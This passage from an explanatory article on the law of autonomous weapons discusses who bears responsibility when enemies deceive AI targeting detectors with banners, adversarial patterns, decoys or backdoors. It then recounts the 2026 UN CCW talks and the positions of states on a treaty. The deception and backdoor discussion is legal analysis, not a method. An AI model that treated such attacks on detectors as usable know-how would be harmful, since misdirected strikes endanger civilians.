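A countermeasure that sends a munition towards civilians raises a different problem, because both sides contribute to the harm. If a hacker takes full control of a drone and flies it into a market, the hacker has carried out an attack. But a banner that makes a targeting system mistake an apartment block for a barracks gives its maker much less control over the munition, which the other side still launches.

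The launching side is better able in practice to prevent such a strike, because it chose the weapon and can test the detector, monitor its results and withdraw it. If an enemy's trick shifted responsibility, an army would have less reason to make its detectors robust and could blame deception whenever it hit civilians. A violation by one side also doesn't release the other from its duties. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law whom Kwik cites, uses the term "parry" for cases where a defender merely diverts violence from its intended target. In his view, this doesn't make the defender the attacker, because the defender isn't using the munition as his own weapon.

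The case against the deceiver is that someone who hangs a banner on an apartment block to attract missiles knows where they may land, while the other side may be unable to recognise the trick. If the law doesn't treat hanging the banner as an attack, the deceiver has no duty to weigh the harm to residents against the military gain. He must still take constant care to spare civilians, but that duty is much less specific.

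Kwik argues that a deceiver's responsibility depends largely on whether they could foresee violence. He goes further than the Oslo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law written by experts in 2020.

| What the deceiver wants | Is the deceiver an attacker, according to Kwik? | Oslo Manual, as Kwik reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its own side | Yes | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | Yes, and possibly guilty of a war crime | Yes |
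| The weapon wastes its shots on anything else | Yes, if violence is foreseeable | Yes if he intends indiscriminate strikes, no if he only foresees them |
| The weapon makes more errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is | No separate rule |

The third row includes a British deception from the Second World War, in which Britain sent Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably aimed to draw bombs away from military targets, not to destroy homes. Under Kwik's test, that aim alone wouldn't excuse a similar deception of a detector today. If the deceivers could foresee strikes on homes, they would have to weigh the harm and reduce it where they could.

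Foreseeability is a sensible test, but it would seldom hold anyone responsible for harm from computed patterns, because their effects in experiments varied widely with distance and with the network under attack. A soldier who can't predict whether a pattern will work can hardly predict which building a missile will hit instead. Decoys are much more predictable. Anyone who puts an inflatable tank in a school playground should expect a strike there, so responsibility under Kwik's test may be clearest for the crudest deceptions. Responsibility is also clear for backdoors, since the attacker chooses the trigger and the error in advance.

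Kwik also argues for shifting responsibility on the grounds that even a careful army often can't detect a deception before it takes effect. This argument is more convincing for hidden changes to data than for physical patterns, which usually have to be large enough for a camera to resolve. A drone's owner may see a large banner, even without knowing what it does to the detector.

Both sides can be responsible. Even when Kwik treats the deceiver as the attacker, the drone's owner must keep monitoring its systems and protecting them against foreseeable deceptions. A court could therefore fault one army for hanging the banner and the other for ignoring earlier failures. In struggles for control, however, the Oslo Manual says that responsibility may be impossible to attribute to either side.

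Proof would be difficult in any case. Kwik suggests inferring the deceiver's intent from the technical design of the countermeasure and urges armies to keep good records. But the army whose drone hit the civilians holds those records, and it has an interest in blaming the enemy.

### The UN talks and their outcome

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. Their group of experts adopted a non-binding text on 4 September 2026, for a review conference in November to consider.

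The text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair recorded that the definition depends on a weapon's capabilities, not on its purpose or primary function. The American directive's definition depends instead on how the armed force intends to use a weapon. If the Hornet really can select trucks by itself, it would apparently fall within the UN definition even if its crews approved every strike. Drones that can only follow a target chosen by a pilot would not, although deception can affect their trackers too.

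The requirements on reliability changed repeatedly during 2026.

| Text | Testing | Predictability and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of December 2025 | Tests that include realistic simulations of the weapon's use | Users must be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately |
| Draft of July 2026 | Tests in realistic and variable conditions | Identification, selection and engagement must be adequately predictable and reliable |
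| Text adopted in September 2026 | Measures so that people can understand the weapon's use and effects in different circumstances | Explicit references removed |

The third row combines two accounts. The chair described the measures in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames the United States and Russia, among others, for weakening the text. The chair had tried to save the disputed paragraph the day before the text was adopted. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also an automatic transcript, he says that some delegations didn't regard the paragraph's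 terms as agreed concepts in the law of armed conflict, and that he has added an explanation of them.

The December draft does not mention deliberate deception of a weapon's sensors or software. It mentions countermeasures only in a provision that would let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and for developing defences against them. Neither the chair's summary of the September text nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a clause on deception, though neither is complete. A duty to test in "variable" conditions might cover deception by an enemy, but a government could read it as covering only weather and terrain. The American directive is clearer because it names spoofing and decoys.

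The December draft would also limit an autonomous weapon's area of operation, operating time and number of attacks. These limits reduce the harm from a detector's errors, whether or not deception caused them. They are less effective for a fleet of drones that share a model if they apply to each drone separately. A limit of one attack per drone would still allow 1,000 drones to make 1,000 attacks because of the same error.

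The review conference began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limitations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

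### Positions for and against a treaty

The ICRC regretted the outcome and wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A deceiver could add to that risk, since the weapon might mistake an unarmed person for a soldier because of a pattern they are wearing or carrying.

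About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026) lists Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the disagreements.

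The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law already applies in full, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does. Existing law does apply to these weapons, and it prohibits armies from using any weapon they can't direct at military targets. But it doesn't specify how many false positives are too many or whether testers must try to deceive a detector. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington and Moscow prefer national guidelines, and that the United States sought flexibility over human judgement.

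Turkey also opposes a binding instrument. It said on 4 September that the text should not require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Without access to the data or the detector, other governments would have to take each state's word that its weapon had passed a review.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would avoid the need for consensus. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated outside the CCW, but the United States and Russia never joined it. Russia has already said that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum is counterproductive.
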